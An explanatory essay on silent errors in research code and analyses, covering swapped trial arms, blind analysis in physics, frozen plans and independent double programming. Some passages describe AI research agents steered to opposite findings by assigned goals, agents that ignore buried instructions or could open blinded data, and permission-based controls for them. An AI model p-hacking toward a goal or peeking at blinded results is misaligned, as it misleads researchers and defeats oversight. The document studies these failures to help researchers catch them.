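# Catching silent errors in AI-generated research code and analyses

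## What a silent error is and why a finished run does not reveal it

Most empirical research now relies on code to clean and combine data, fit statistical models and produce results. A silent error is a mistake in that code, or in the handling of the data, that raises no error message and yields a plausible but wrong result. Because the program finishes and the numbers look reasonable, the researcher can report them without noticing the mistake. *Testing Scientific Software* (Kanewala and Bieman, 2018), a review of 62 studies, describes such mistakes as subtle faults that change a program's output without making it crash. Either a person or a research agent can introduce them. A research agent is an AI system that plans, writes and runs analyses or experiments and reports the results with little human help.

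A crash does much less harm than a silent error. If the code asks for a column that does not exist, the program halts and prints the line number where it failed, so there is no result to publish. But the computer checks only whether it can carry out each instruction, not whether the instruction suits the study. That depends on what the codes in the data file mean, and that information is usually in a separate document or somebody's memory.

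Silent error also differs from fabrication, the invention of data or results. A fabricated number has no measurement or no computation behind it, whereas a silent error comes from a real computation on real data, and anyone who runs the same code on the same file will get the same wrong answer. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. In *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis*, Baldridge, Bellinger and colleagues (2024) read 884 retraction notices from clinical and translational research, after excluding papers that a retraction database linked to gross misconduct. They still found wording, such as data that were "lost", that made them wonder whether it concealed something worse.

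P-hacking means trying one analysis after another until one gives the desired result, usually a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if chance alone were at work. Each of those analyses may be free of bugs. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two AI agents the same American health survey and opposite goals. One had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, the other to find no correlation, and both had to keep to defensible choices about weighting, exclusions and adjustment. The first agent reported a depression score 0.045 points lower for every 10 nanomoles per litre of vitamin D, with a p-value of 0.0006; the second reported an effect of practically zero, with a p-value of 0.855. These results conflict less than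 they seem to, because the second agent's confidence interval, on the same scale, runs from −0.050 to +0.060 and so includes the first agent's estimate. Fa and Culjak attribute the difference to analytic choices. Someone checking either script line by line for bugs could find none, because the fault lies in how the agent selected the analysis.

### From the raw file to the sentence

A silent error can enter at any step of an analysis. Raw data often arrive in several files, such as one with patients' details and one with laboratory results, which the code has to join on a patient number. If two hospitals both number their patients from 1, a lookup that takes the first match will give patient 17 at the second hospital the blood values of patient 17 at the first. The joined table still has the expected number of rows, so a row count will not reveal the error.

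Silent errors can also enter at the next step, data cleaning. Many data files mark a missing answer with a number such as 99, which looks like severe pain on a scale from 0 to 100. If 190 patients average 40 and ten more left the question blank, the mean comes out at 42.95 instead of 40, even though every value is inside the permitted range. The opposite error, turning real data into missing data, occurred in a study of radiotherapy for breast cancer. Retraction Watch reported in *Error in one line of code sinks cancer study* (2016) that one line had set several variables to "unknown" for most of the women. In one subgroup, the irradiated women had appeared to die of breast cancer at 1.32 times the rate of the others. After the correction, the figure was 0.89.

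To compare two groups, a model uses a column that records which group each person belongs to. Reversing the labels in that column changes the sign of the effect. The script then has to pick one figure from a table of results. If it always takes the third column, it may return the unadjusted estimate instead of the adjusted one after a colleague inserts a new column. Errors can also occur in the text of the paper. If the author reruns everything without a dozen ineligible patients and updates the tables but forgets the abstract, the abstract will still report a number from the earlier run, which is wrong even though the code is correct.

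Mistakes of these kinds do get published. Of the 884 retraction notices that Baldridge and colleagues collected, 248 (28%) described problems in preparing or analysing data, including a faulty merge and survey responses with switched labels. This is a share of retractions and not the rate of errors in research, because mistakes that nobody notices don't lead to retractions.

### A trial with its arms swapped

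Reversed labels make the best example, because one character can turn a finding upside down. Imagine a trial with 400 patients. Half receive a new drug and half receive usual care, and the outcome is admission to hospital within six months. The drug is harmful: 60 of the 200 patients who take it end up in hospital, against 40 of the 200 in usual care. In the raw file a column named `arm` holds a 1 for usual care and a 2 for the drug, as the codebook (the document that explains the codes) states. The statistical model needs a column of zeros and ones, so the analyst writes:

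`treated = 1 if arm == 1 else 0`

The comparison should have been with 2. Everything after this line is correct.

| | Correct line | Swapped line |
|---|---|---|
| Rows in the table | 400 | 400 |
| Patients labelled "drug" / "usual care" | 200 / 200 | 200 / 200 |
| Admissions labelled "drug" | 60 (30%) | 40 (20%) |
| Admissions labelled "usual care" | 40 (20%) | 60 (30%) |
| Difference, drug minus usual care | +10 points | −10 points |
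| 95% confidence interval | +1.6 to +18.4 | −18.4 to −1.6 |
| p-value | 0.021 | 0.021 |

The row counts agree because the faulty line drops nobody. The p-value agrees because swapping the labels changes only the sign of the test statistic, which a two-sided test ignores. The usual test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error, √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)), where p is the overall admission rate, here 0.25, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the arms. That gives 0.10 / 0.0433 = 2.31 with the correct labels and −2.31 with the swapped ones. A plot shows two bars, at 20% and 30%, with error bars of ordinary length, and only the captions have changed places. The table of patients' ages and illnesses at the start of the trial doesn't reveal the swap either, because randomisation made the two arms alike. With ten times as many patients and the same rates, the test statistic would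 be −7.3, and the evidence that the harmful drug works would look even stronger.

Exposing the swap requires information from outside the model's output. The analyst could cross-tabulate `arm` and `treated` and compare the result with the codebook. A pharmacy record would show hundreds of doses going to patients whom the table lists under usual care. If the arms had been unequal, say 205 and 195, comparing their sizes with the enrolment log would also have exposed the swap, but many trials aim for equal arms.

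Researchers have published this mistake. Deng, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Retraction*, withdrew a paper on a gene variant and liver cancer more than two years after it appeared, because a reanalysis showed that they had switched the experimental and control groups and reported the opposite of what they had found. The data were not in question. A trial of a support programme for patients with chronic lung disease went wrong at the same step as the example, recoding 1 and 2 into 0 and 1. The analyst had written test programs, but according to the notice that FlowingData quoted in *Study retracted after finding a mistaken recoding of the data* (2019), their output showed the variable "arm" without labels. In the corrected analysis, which NEJM Journal Watch summarised, patients in the programme had 1.4 admissions and emergency visits in six months, compared with 0.7 under usual care.

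### Why research code usually lacks a test oracle

Programmers outside research catch many such slips by testing. They run the program on an input whose correct output they already know, and compare the results. A test oracle is an independent way of knowing the correct output. For a payroll program, the oracle is a payslip that somebody worked out by hand. The drug trial has no oracle because nobody yet knows how the drug affects admissions, which is what the study is meant to find out.

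Kanewala and Bieman found this difficulty throughout the literature on scientific software, along with related ones that are less obvious. A simulation's output may be so complex that no expert can work out what to expect. Uncertainty in the model may mean that no single answer is correct. When a rough answer is available, the tester still has to decide how large a discrepancy to attribute to rounding, and that allowance can hide a real fault. Kanewala and Bieman's literature search ended in January 2013, but these difficulties have little to do with the tools of the time.

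The review also describes how scientists tend to see the code and the scientific model as one thing, so they run the code to judge the model and seldom to look for faults in the code. It mentions scientists who believed they had to change the physics in their model or invent a new algorithm, and later discovered that small coding faults were to blame. Without an oracle, an odd result has at least two possible explanations, a wrong model or faulty code, and people tend not to look for an explanation when a result looks right. In the invented trial, most readers would have guessed the swapped answer, that the new drug keeps people out of hospital.

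Several of the studies in the review use metamorphic testing, a partial substitute for knowing the right answer. It checks how the output changes when the tester changes the input in a known way. In the drug trial, the script with the swapped line passes three good tests of this kind. Shuffling the rows changes nothing, entering every patient twice leaves both admission rates as they were, and exchanging the codes 1 and 2 in the raw file reverses the sign of the effect.

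### Research agents and the missing target

Fa and Culjak use this gap to argue that AI agents' findings in the empirical sciences should count as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. An agent that writes software can check each version against specifications, tests and users' complaints, and every failure rules out some wrong programs. An agent that analyses data can rerun its code just as fast with other exclusions or another model, but rerunning it cannot rule out a wrong account of nature. Only a new experiment could do that, and the agent has no access to one. Repeated analysis therefore adds plausible explanations without eliminating wrong ones, and a significant p-value gets treated like a passed test.

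This argument seems right about whether vitamin D protects against depression, but it is weaker when applied to silent errors. Whether a script computes what its author intended is a question about software, and the answer doesn't depend on laboratory work. New experiments may not help answer it. If a second team repeats the drug trial with 400 new patients but reuses the first team's script, it will very likely "confirm" that the drug works.

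Made-up data can reveal the error. The analyst or the agent can create a fake raw file in which 30% of patients with code 2 and 20% of those with code 1 go to hospital, then run the whole script on it. The correct script prints a difference of +10 percentage points, while the one with the codes swapped prints −10. This part of the analysis does have a test oracle, because the tester chose the answer in advance.

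The method has limits. The made-up file has to enter at the first step, because a file that already contains a finished `treated` column bypasses the faulty line. If the analyst misread the codebook rather than mistyped a digit, the same misreading will go into the made-up data and the test will pass. Made-up files are also tidier than real ones, with no repeated patient numbers or stray 99s unless someone adds them. Testing the code also won't catch an outdated number that an author copied into the text from an earlier run.

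AI agents now handle much research work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude also led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, by the company's count, which used ratings by Claude models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents at OpenAI completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March.

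Success rates like these depend on a person or tool being able to recognise success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used an AI classifier for its January to July figures and counted only tasks for which it could find a ground-truth outcome, leaving out those where the outcome was uncertain. This is a reasonable way to measure progress, but it excludes tasks with no reliable way to check the result, where a silent error would be hardest to see.

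## Expectation in measurement and the practice of hiding results, from the 1910s on

Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge in the 1910s by watching charged drops of oil fall. His value was about 0.6% too low because he had the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. In *Cargo Cult Science*, an address to graduates of the California Institute of Technology, the physicist Richard Feynman (1974) said that each later measurement came out a little higher than the one before, until the numbers settled at the right value.

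According to Feynman, a physicist whose number was far above Millikan's would look for something wrong and find it, while one whose number was close "didn't look so hard". This habit of searching harder for mistakes when a result is unexpected or unwelcome is called uneven checking. It makes it easier to miss silent errors that push a result towards what everybody expects.

The story has become a standard example of bias, but Feynman gave no figures. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) lists the published values that its author could obtain. These are the original measurements, without the review articles:

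| Year | Experimenter | Method | Charge (10⁻¹⁹ coulomb) | Distance from modern value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | Oil drops | 1.5920 ± 0.0030 | −0.64% |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-rays | 1.5924 ± 0.0023 | −0.61% |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.5988 ± 0.0048 | −0.21% |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6031 ± 0.0010 | +0.06% |
| 1935 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.6028 ± 0.0008 | +0.04% |
| 1935 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6023 ± 0.0002 | +0.01% |
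| 1935 | Söderman | X-rays | 1.6030 ± 0.0010 | +0.05% |
| 1936 | Kellström | Oil drops | 1.6071 ± 0.0037 | +0.31% |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drops | 1.5850 ± 0.0027 | −1.07% |
| 1937 | von Friesen | Electron diffraction | 1.5998 ± 0.0017 | −0.15% |

The values in the table jump within about three years, when physicists turn to X-rays, rather than climbing slowly. Bearden's first result is already slightly too high. SciPython's author finds only two experiments without oil drops that look tied to Millikan's number, and the error bar of one of them reaches the modern value. The other, Wadlund's, matches Millikan's result to the last digit (4.774 in the units of the time), though that may be a coincidence. The table therefore gives little support to the creeping numbers in Feynman's story, but it cannot refute his explanation, because it would not include values that physicists discarded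 before publication.

Other episodes fit the explanation better. In 1915 Einstein and de Haas measured the electron's g-factor, a number that describes its magnetism. Their model predicted 1 and they found 1.02 ± 0.10, although the correct value is about 2. According to Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, the American physicist Barnett had independently obtained 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result, he repeated his experiments and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4.

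Jeng also describes silent errors that predate computers. Nichols and Hull made one of the first measurements of the pressure of light, and their result agreed with Maxwell's theory to within 1%. Bell and Green later checked the calculation and found a wrong physical constant, base-ten logarithms used in place of natural ones, and several unit conversion mistakes. Correcting these errors increased the disagreement to 10%. Jeng thinks Nichols and Hull would have rechecked their arithmetic if the errors had moved the result away from the theory, which is plausible, but nobody can test it now.

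In 1978 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal reviewed 21 psychology studies in which human observers' records could be compared with a machine's. The studies covered about 140,000 observations by more than 300 observers. According to Jeng, about two-thirds of the recording errors favoured the observer's own hypothesis, compared with the half expected from unbiased observers. Jeng does not report how many errors there were, so the result shows their direction but not how often they occurred. The observers may have made more errors that favoured their hypothesis, or noticed and corrected more of those that didn't, but in either case the errors would not cancel out in a large sample.

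The broadest historical test in physics is in Klein and Roodman's 2005 review, *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*. They compared published measurements of four quantities, including the neutron lifetime, with the average physicists accepted at the time and with the value accepted in 2004. They used chi-squared, which sums the squared distances in units of each measurement's stated uncertainty and should come to about 83 for about 83 measurements. It was 131 around the old averages and 250 around the modern values. The measurements were therefore closer to the averages accepted at the time, although they scattered more widely around both than their stated uncertainties predicted.

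Klein and Roodman call this effect "not striking" and offer an innocent explanation, that laboratories sharing a technique also share its undiscovered flaws. Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, adds that the big shifts coincide with big gains in accuracy, which suggests a new technique. Shared flaws and uneven checking both make neighbouring results agree, so old measurements cannot settle the question. Uneven checking was not measured directly until a randomised experiment in 2025.

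### Hiding the answer from oneself

Physicists adopted blind analysis without waiting for proof that expectations biased their results. In a blind analysis, the analyst finishes and checks the work before seeing the real result. An early example is Frank Dunnington's measurement of the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, published in the early 1930s. The result depended on the angle between the electron source and the detector, and Dunnington asked his machinist to make that angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees. According to Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, Dunnington measured the angle accurately only when he was ready to publish. Until then he could not compute the answer, so he could not, in his words, "unconsciously work toward a certain value".

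Klein and Roodman describe several ways in which an analyst who sees the answer can do that. One is the choice of cuts, the criteria for keeping or discarding recorded particle collisions ("events"). Suppose an analyst applies ten cuts to 2,500 events, and each cut should keep 90%. About 872 events should remain. If the analyst watches the result while setting the cuts, and each cut ends up keeping 1% more events than it should, 963 remain. The surplus of 91 is three times the statistical uncertainty of about 30, so it looks like a signal. Klein and Roodman concede that a bias of this size takes some work to produce.

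They consider stopping bias, another kind, to be the most common in their field. The analyst keeps finding and fixing mistakes until the answer agrees with expectation, and then stops. Every correction may be right, but the mistakes that remain when the search ends bias the result. This is the most important kind of bias for silent errors.

William Fairbank's group got quite different results when its members could no longer see them during the analysis. The group had measured the electric charge on small niobium spheres and found −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328 times the electron's charge. The first and third values are very near the one-third charge that a free quark could carry. The calculation involved several corrections and decisions about which runs to accept, and the physicist Luis Alvarez suggested a blind analysis. The group added a random number to the data, finished the calculations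 and only then subtracted it. Jeng reports the new charges as +0.189 and +0.253, which fit no major theory. The group published nothing more on free quarks, according to *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016).

Klein and Roodman date the modern practice of hiding results to about 1990 and E791, an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory that searched for a very rare particle decay. The practice then spread steadily. Roodman writes that physicists at BABAR, a large experiment in California, had reservations at first but later made it their standard method.

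### Three ways of blinding an analysis

When a measurement ends in one number, the program adds a **secret offset**, a constant hidden from the analyst, before printing the result. A physicist used this method to measure charm mixing (the way certain particles turn into their own antiparticles) for a doctoral thesis. Theory put the quantity below 1%. Every test run on real data printed the result plus a random number, which stayed the same because the program drew it from the same seed each time. The runs below are invented. The last two columns, which the analyst does not see, give the true result under two possible offsets.

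| Run | Change since the last run | Printed | True result if offset is +2.7 | True result if offset is +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 3.3% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| 2 | None | 3.3% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| 3 | Slightly stricter cuts | 3.4% | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| 4 | New calibration file | 1.4% | −1.3% | 1.1% |

A printed 3.3% could be an unexciting 0.6% or a striking 3.0%, so it gives the analyst no reason to look for a bug or to stop looking. The analyst can still compare runs because the offset cancels when one result is subtracted from another. Stricter cuts moved the result by 0.1 points, which is not unusual. The calibration file moved it by 2 points, far more than expected, and the analyst should find out why. If the analyst had been able to see the true results, and they were the ones in the last column, the same file would have changed an embarrassing 3.1% to a comfortable 1.1%, and the analyst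 might have welcomed the change.

The offset has to come from a range wide enough to cover both dull and surprising results. Even then, the analyst can see whether a change moved the result up or down. KTeV, another particle experiment, hid the direction too by multiplying the result by +1 or −1, chosen at random, before adding the offset. The physicists had to stop hiding the sign before the final unblinding so they could fully evaluate their systematic errors.

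**A closed signal region.** A search for a rare decay looks for a handful of events with a particular mass and momentum. Before looking at that region of the data, the team designs its cuts using simulations and the events just outside the region. It also predicts how many ordinary "background" events should fall inside by chance. Hiding the region matters a great deal when there are so few events, because almost any one of them has something unusual about it that could justify keeping or discarding it. Roodman adds that the closed region should start out larger than the final one, so that the team can set its boundaries blind as well. The method requires knowing where a signal would be. This was possible in the search for the Higgs boson, and according to *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics* (2021), the experiments formally approved their selection before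 looking. It is much harder in a search for an unknown particle of unknown mass.

**Simulated events mixed into the data.** Roodman suggests that when an analyst has to study the events being counted, a colleague could add an unknown number of simulated events to the data and remove them at the end. If the analyst counts 140 events and only the colleague knows that 37 are simulated, the analyst cannot tell whether the real count is high or low. The simulated events have to resemble real ones closely, or the analyst could pick them out. This method can also expose some silent errors. For example, if the code should keep 90% of such events but loses half of the simulated ones, it is discarding real signal too.

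### Unblinding

In large collaborations, revealing the result is a formal step that the analysts do not take alone. At BABAR they present the analysis while it is still blind, colleagues ask for changes, and a wider group or a review committee decides when to reveal the result. By then the cuts, the background estimate and the error analysis should be final. Some teams unblind in stages. *Muon g-2* (2024) describes a scheme for combining more than 50 data sets that feed into a prediction of the muon's magnetism. Each set has its own offset on top of a common one. A separate person, the "blinder", first removes the individual offsets so that the analysts can compare the sets, and removes the common offset only when all the work is done.

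Physicists disagree about what may change in an analysis after the result is revealed. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) says the collaboration must accept the result without changing any step, or the analysis is not fully blind. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* allows an exception when people would think the team stupid not to change anything, for example if every dark-matter candidate had appeared at midnight on the first weekend of the month. Klein and Roodman, quoted by Golub, see no reason to publish an analysis known to be wrong just because it was blind.

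For silent errors the permissive rule is better, since a known bug must be fixed. But researchers may find a bug after unblinding because the result looked wrong, so the honest course is to publish the results from before and after the correction and say when it was made. A group in Irvine that measured gravity did something like this. Its members knew the mass of one component only to 1% until they had finished, to guard against what they called "slackening of analysis effort". They published the blind result and later a separate one with improvements.

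### Objections, and an error that survived

In 2015 the social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter argued in *Nature* that biology, psychology and the social sciences should also adopt blind analysis, because researchers in those fields also debug and exclude data while they can see the results. The technique was not well known outside physics. *Blind data analysis can contribute to reproducible research* (2016), a Scientifically Sound post about their article, describes the technique as new to its author. In the previous section's invented drug trial, a colleague could blind the analysis simply by renaming the two arms A and B without telling the analyst which is which.

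Golub thinks that physics should not have adopted blind analysis. He argues that the evidence of bias is thin, and that blinding makes it harder to track down systematic errors and notice the unexpected. His main example, taken from Klein and Roodman, is a search for a rare pion decay in which the team concentrated on reducing background because an earlier experiment had set a very low limit. The team then heard that physicists at CERN had seen the decay at about a hundred times that limit. The signal was in the team's own data and "could have been seen on the first day". The team was not doing a blind analysis and missed the signal because of what it expected, so the example is closer to an argument for Klein and Roodman's side. Klein and Roodman do take the worry about exploration seriously, and they address it by leaving part of the data open.

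Blinding also takes effort. Symmetry's *the facts and nothing but the facts* says that blind analyses are harder to design, take longer, and leave some scientists studying fake data. But Klein and Roodman write that in the cases they reviewed, the delay came only from people checking more carefully before they looked at the results. No one seems to have measured how much effort blinding adds, or how many mistakes the extra checking found.

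Blinding removes a motive for uneven checking, but its most serious limit is that it does not find errors. When the charm-mixing student received permission to unblind, the result agreed with expectations. At the thesis defence an examiner asked a question, and while working out the answer the student discovered a sign error in the code. The error changed the result only slightly, but it had not been found during the blind phase or by the review committee. It had probably been in the code from the start, in which case comparing runs could not have revealed it either, because an error that affects every run equally causes no jump between them. The same holds for the swapped arms in the drug trial.

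### Frozen plans

A frozen plan is an analysis plan that the researcher fixes before seeing any results. Preregistration means also depositing that plan, with a date, in a public registry. Medical journals came to require it for clinical trials because, as Klein and Roodman note, some experimenters had repeated trials until they got the result they wanted. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or accept evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. The textbook chapter *Confirmation Bias and Organized Skepticism* lists decisions made in advance, such as the choice of significance threshold, among the ways to curb it.

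Blind analysis is better suited to debugging than a frozen plan, because the analyst can keep changing the method while the result is hidden. Under a frozen plan, the researcher can see the result but may no longer change the method. A plan may specify a comparison of the drug with usual care, and the script with the swapped codes still appears to follow it exactly.

*CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a system for brain-imaging research, applies the idea to AI agents. A language model turns a question into a plan that names the effect and its expected direction, the patient groups, the variables to adjust for, the number of tests and the criteria for success. Before any outcome data are read, the software locks the plan and computes a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. Ordinary scripts then run the analysis. Five fixed checks decide whether the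 agent may report the finding: correction for the number of tests, adjustment for differences between scanners and sites, statistical power, stability under alternative analyses, and replication in a second group of people.

To test the system, Wei and colleagues built 150 claims, each with a deliberate flaw. CONFIRM accepted 0 to 3% of them, depending on how strictly it was set, while four other methods, including panels of language models, accepted 23 to 38%. Most of the difference came from the check on scanners and sites. Without that check, the strictest setting would have accepted 24% of the flawed claims instead of none, while removing any other single check added at most two percentage points. Freezing the plan did not contribute to the difference, because all the methods judged claims whose plans were already frozen. The test somewhat favoured CONFIRM, since most of the planted flaws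 were kinds that its checks are designed to catch.

The strictest setting also withheld 59% of the 51 claims that the scientific literature supports. It is unclear how many of these were false alarms, because 87% of them had failed to replicate in the second group. Locking the plan is a sensible design, but Wei and colleagues did not test it separately. It would catch some silent errors by accident. If swapped labels reverse an effect, the result contradicts the direction in the plan and the system withholds it. In the drug trial, however, the expected result in the plan would have been fewer admissions with the drug. The faulty script produces that result, so it would not contradict the plan.

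### Blinding an AI agent

Particle physicists have also applied blinding to AI agents. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026) describes JFC, a system in which Claude agents plan an analysis of archived collision data, write and run the code, review each other's work and draft the report. The agents are instructed never to open the signal region before approval. They first work with artificial data that match the predictions exactly. Next, they run the analysis on a random 10% of the real signal region and complete a seven-point checklist, which includes checking whether the fit recovers a signal the agents deliberately added. The system then stops until a human approves the full unblinding, requests changes or ends the analysis.

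Moreno and colleagues compared nine of the resulting numbers with published values, and eight were within two standard deviations. They did not run the same analyses without blinding, so they could not measure its effect. An analysis can still change after the approval. In one analysis of the Higgs boson, the first unblinded fit gave a signal strength of 0.34 ± 1.20, where 1 means perfect agreement with theory. The agent then noticed that it had given the main background an arbitrary uncertainty of 35% instead of using the measurement it had already made from the data. Using that measurement in the fit changed the result to 1.20 ± 1.13.

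The correction was an improvement on its merits. But the agents' reviews and the human approval had missed the omission, and the agent found it only after the first fit gave a low value. That value was only about half a standard deviation below 1, which is not statistically unusual. A single run cannot show whether the agent would have found the omission if the first fit had given 1.20, and by the strict rule the final result is no longer blind.

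Hiding the result does not remove what a language model learned about the subject in training. Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, hid the names instead. He gave Claude tables of 100 genes for each of four cancers and asked for the 20 best drug targets based only on the data, once with the real gene names and once with codes such as "Gene_088". On average, 16% of the top 20 changed. For colorectal cancer, the well-known cancer gene KRAS ranked first under its own name and fifth under a code. Claude's justification in the named version cited existing drugs against KRAS, which were not in the table. In a similar test with about 500 large American companies, hiding the stock symbols changed an average of 35% of the top 20 picks over five repetitions.

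These figures measure how much the lists differed, and they probably overstate the effect of the names. Language models' answers vary between runs, and Cuccarese reports no comparison of two runs with the names visible to show how much of the change is chance. The gene lists also come from one run per condition. He does not claim that the blinded lists are better. Both versions found the same approved drug targets, and knowing that a gene is treatable may be useful. Codes don't always hide a gene's identity, since a mutation rate of 42% in colorectal cancer is enough to identify KRAS. Whether agents also lean towards an answer that the prompt asks them to confirm is a separate question.

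Telling an agent not to look at hidden results is weak protection when it can open the files. Moreno and colleagues report that agents tend to ignore instructions buried in a long context. Their example is the font size in plots, where a lapse is easy to see. A look at hidden data might show up only in the trace, which is the full log of the agent's steps, code, tool calls and outputs. The agent could also uncover the result unintentionally, for example by tabulating admissions by arm, which is the hidden result, while repairing a failed join in the drug trial. A secret offset doesn't help if the agent can read the program that adds it. The charm-mixing student had the seed in the script and could have subtracted the offset at any time, so the method worked only because the student chose not to.

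For an agent, file permissions should enforce that restraint. The outcome column or the signal region can be stored in an account that the agent cannot read, while a separate program holds the offset, runs the fit and returns only the shifted number. A person releases the rest after approving the analysis, like the blinder in the muon work. Plots and intermediate files need the same protection. At BABAR, a fitted curve drawn over the data would have revealed the hidden result, so the physicists plotted only the differences between the curve and the data.

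## Writing the same program twice, from the 1980s on

Blind analysis did not expose the sign error in the charm-mixing student's code. A second program, written by someone else from the same description, would probably have printed a slightly different number. Comparing separately written programs gives researchers a partial test oracle, because they can see that two answers differ without knowing the right answer.

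Engineers proposed this idea in the late 1970s under the name N-version programming. Several people write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, the computer runs all the versions, and a vote decides the output. The engineers hoped that the programs would fail independently, meaning that a failure in one would not make a failure in another more likely. If two such programs are each wrong on 5% of cases, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. They give the same wrong answer at most that often, because two wrong answers can differ.

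By the mid-1980s people were relying on writing the same program twice to catch errors. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed for too long. Some engineers also wanted to stop checking test results by hand and instead run two versions on many inputs, assuming that the output was correct wherever the versions agreed.

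### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random test cases, a different set for each student so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared all 241 values each one computed with those of a thoroughly tested 28th version.

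The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the failures were independent and version *i* fails with probability pᵢ, the probability that two or more versions fail on the same input is

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) − Σᵢ pᵢ ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ(1 − pⱼ),

which is 1 minus the probability of no failure and the probability of exactly one. Over a million inputs this comes to about 127 shared failures, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, about 100 standard deviations too many. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed together.

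About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. One fault found in only one program was a mistyped index, `y[i]` in place of `y[j]`, which caused 1,297 failures. The shared faults were subtler. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attribute none of the shared faults to the specification. One possible explanation they suggest is that compilers and testing catch random slips but miss common misconceptions. If so, silent errors are especially likely to be shared, because they survive debugging.

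Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson had studied a casual classroom exercise, with too small a task and too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six versions, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

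In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults cannot show whether programs fail independently. Quite different faults can make programs fail on the same input, which is when a vote goes wrong, and they found no sign that Avizienis's group had tested for such shared failures. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs, developed much as the critics recommended. The group that analysed it, which included one of the critics, also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument, but they claimed only that independence failed for their problem, not that a second version was useless.

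### Nine seismic packages

Les Hatton and Andy Roberts tried the comparison on working scientific software. Oil exploration companies use software to process echoes from underground, and because they were competitors, they had each written their own code for the same published algorithms. Hatton (1997), in *The T-Experiments*, describes how nine of these packages processed the same data. A 46-page document fixed the order of the steps and the value of every parameter.

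After reading the tape, the packages agreed to within about 0.001%. The spread was around 8% by the fourth checkpoint and around 100% by the point where a geologist would start interpreting the picture. Agreement had fallen from six significant figures to one, and some interpretations need two or three. Hatton thought the differences were large enough to put a 20-million-dollar well in the wrong place. The disagreement grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code, according to the abstract of Hatton and Roberts's 1994 paper, reproduced in It Will Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021).

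Some faults were easy to recognise because whole traces had moved by one or two samples, the usual sign of a program that starts counting an array at the wrong place. Hatton and Roberts corrected these shifts before they calculated the spread. They also reported several other discrepancies to the developers, who found a fault every time, and fixing it removed the discrepancy. Differences between computers could not explain the spread, because a single package's results still agreed to four figures when it was moved between machines. One bad package could not explain it either, because different packages deviated most at different steps.

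These companies had written testing policies, and the faults had been in the software for some time, so the comparison caught silent errors that other checks had missed. It cannot give a catch rate, because nobody knows which faults all nine packages shared. It also cannot identify which package is wrong. Hatton, in *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method*, reports that each correction brought the outputs closer together, but nobody could say what they were converging on. Some differences were also legitimate. Where companies used proprietary algorithms for the same step, the spread was two to seven times larger, partly because their methods differed.

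### Double programming in clinical trials

Medical statisticians use a version called double programming, in which two people write the analysis separately from the same specification and compare the outputs. *Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming* reports that 24 of the 31 British trials units that replied to a survey used independent programming, mostly for the main outcome of a trial. Gupta and Sabat Stofsel (2025) note that the American drug regulator requires companies to validate their results but does not prescribe this method.

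Double programming would catch the swapped line in the invented drug trial if the second programmer read the codebook correctly. It would miss the swap if the specification reversed the codes or if both programmers misread it in the same way. It would also miss the faulty join of two hospitals' records if both programmers started from the joined file. Mismatches can also be false alarms. In an experiment before Knight and Leveson's, rounding differences made programs look faulty when they had computed essentially the same result.

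It is unclear how often the method works. In *Probability of Undetectable Error in Independent Dual Programming Validation*, Zheng wrote that there was no research on its reliability and offered a mathematical model.

Shared misreadings can cause most of the failures that two programs have in common. If two programs are each wrong on 5% of cases, and half of each one's failures come from a misreading they share, that misreading makes them fail together on 2.5% of cases. On the remaining 97.5%, each fails independently with probability 0.025 / 0.975 = 2.56%, so both fail on a further 0.975 × 0.0256² = 0.06% of cases. The table assumes a yes-or-no output, so two wrong answers always match.

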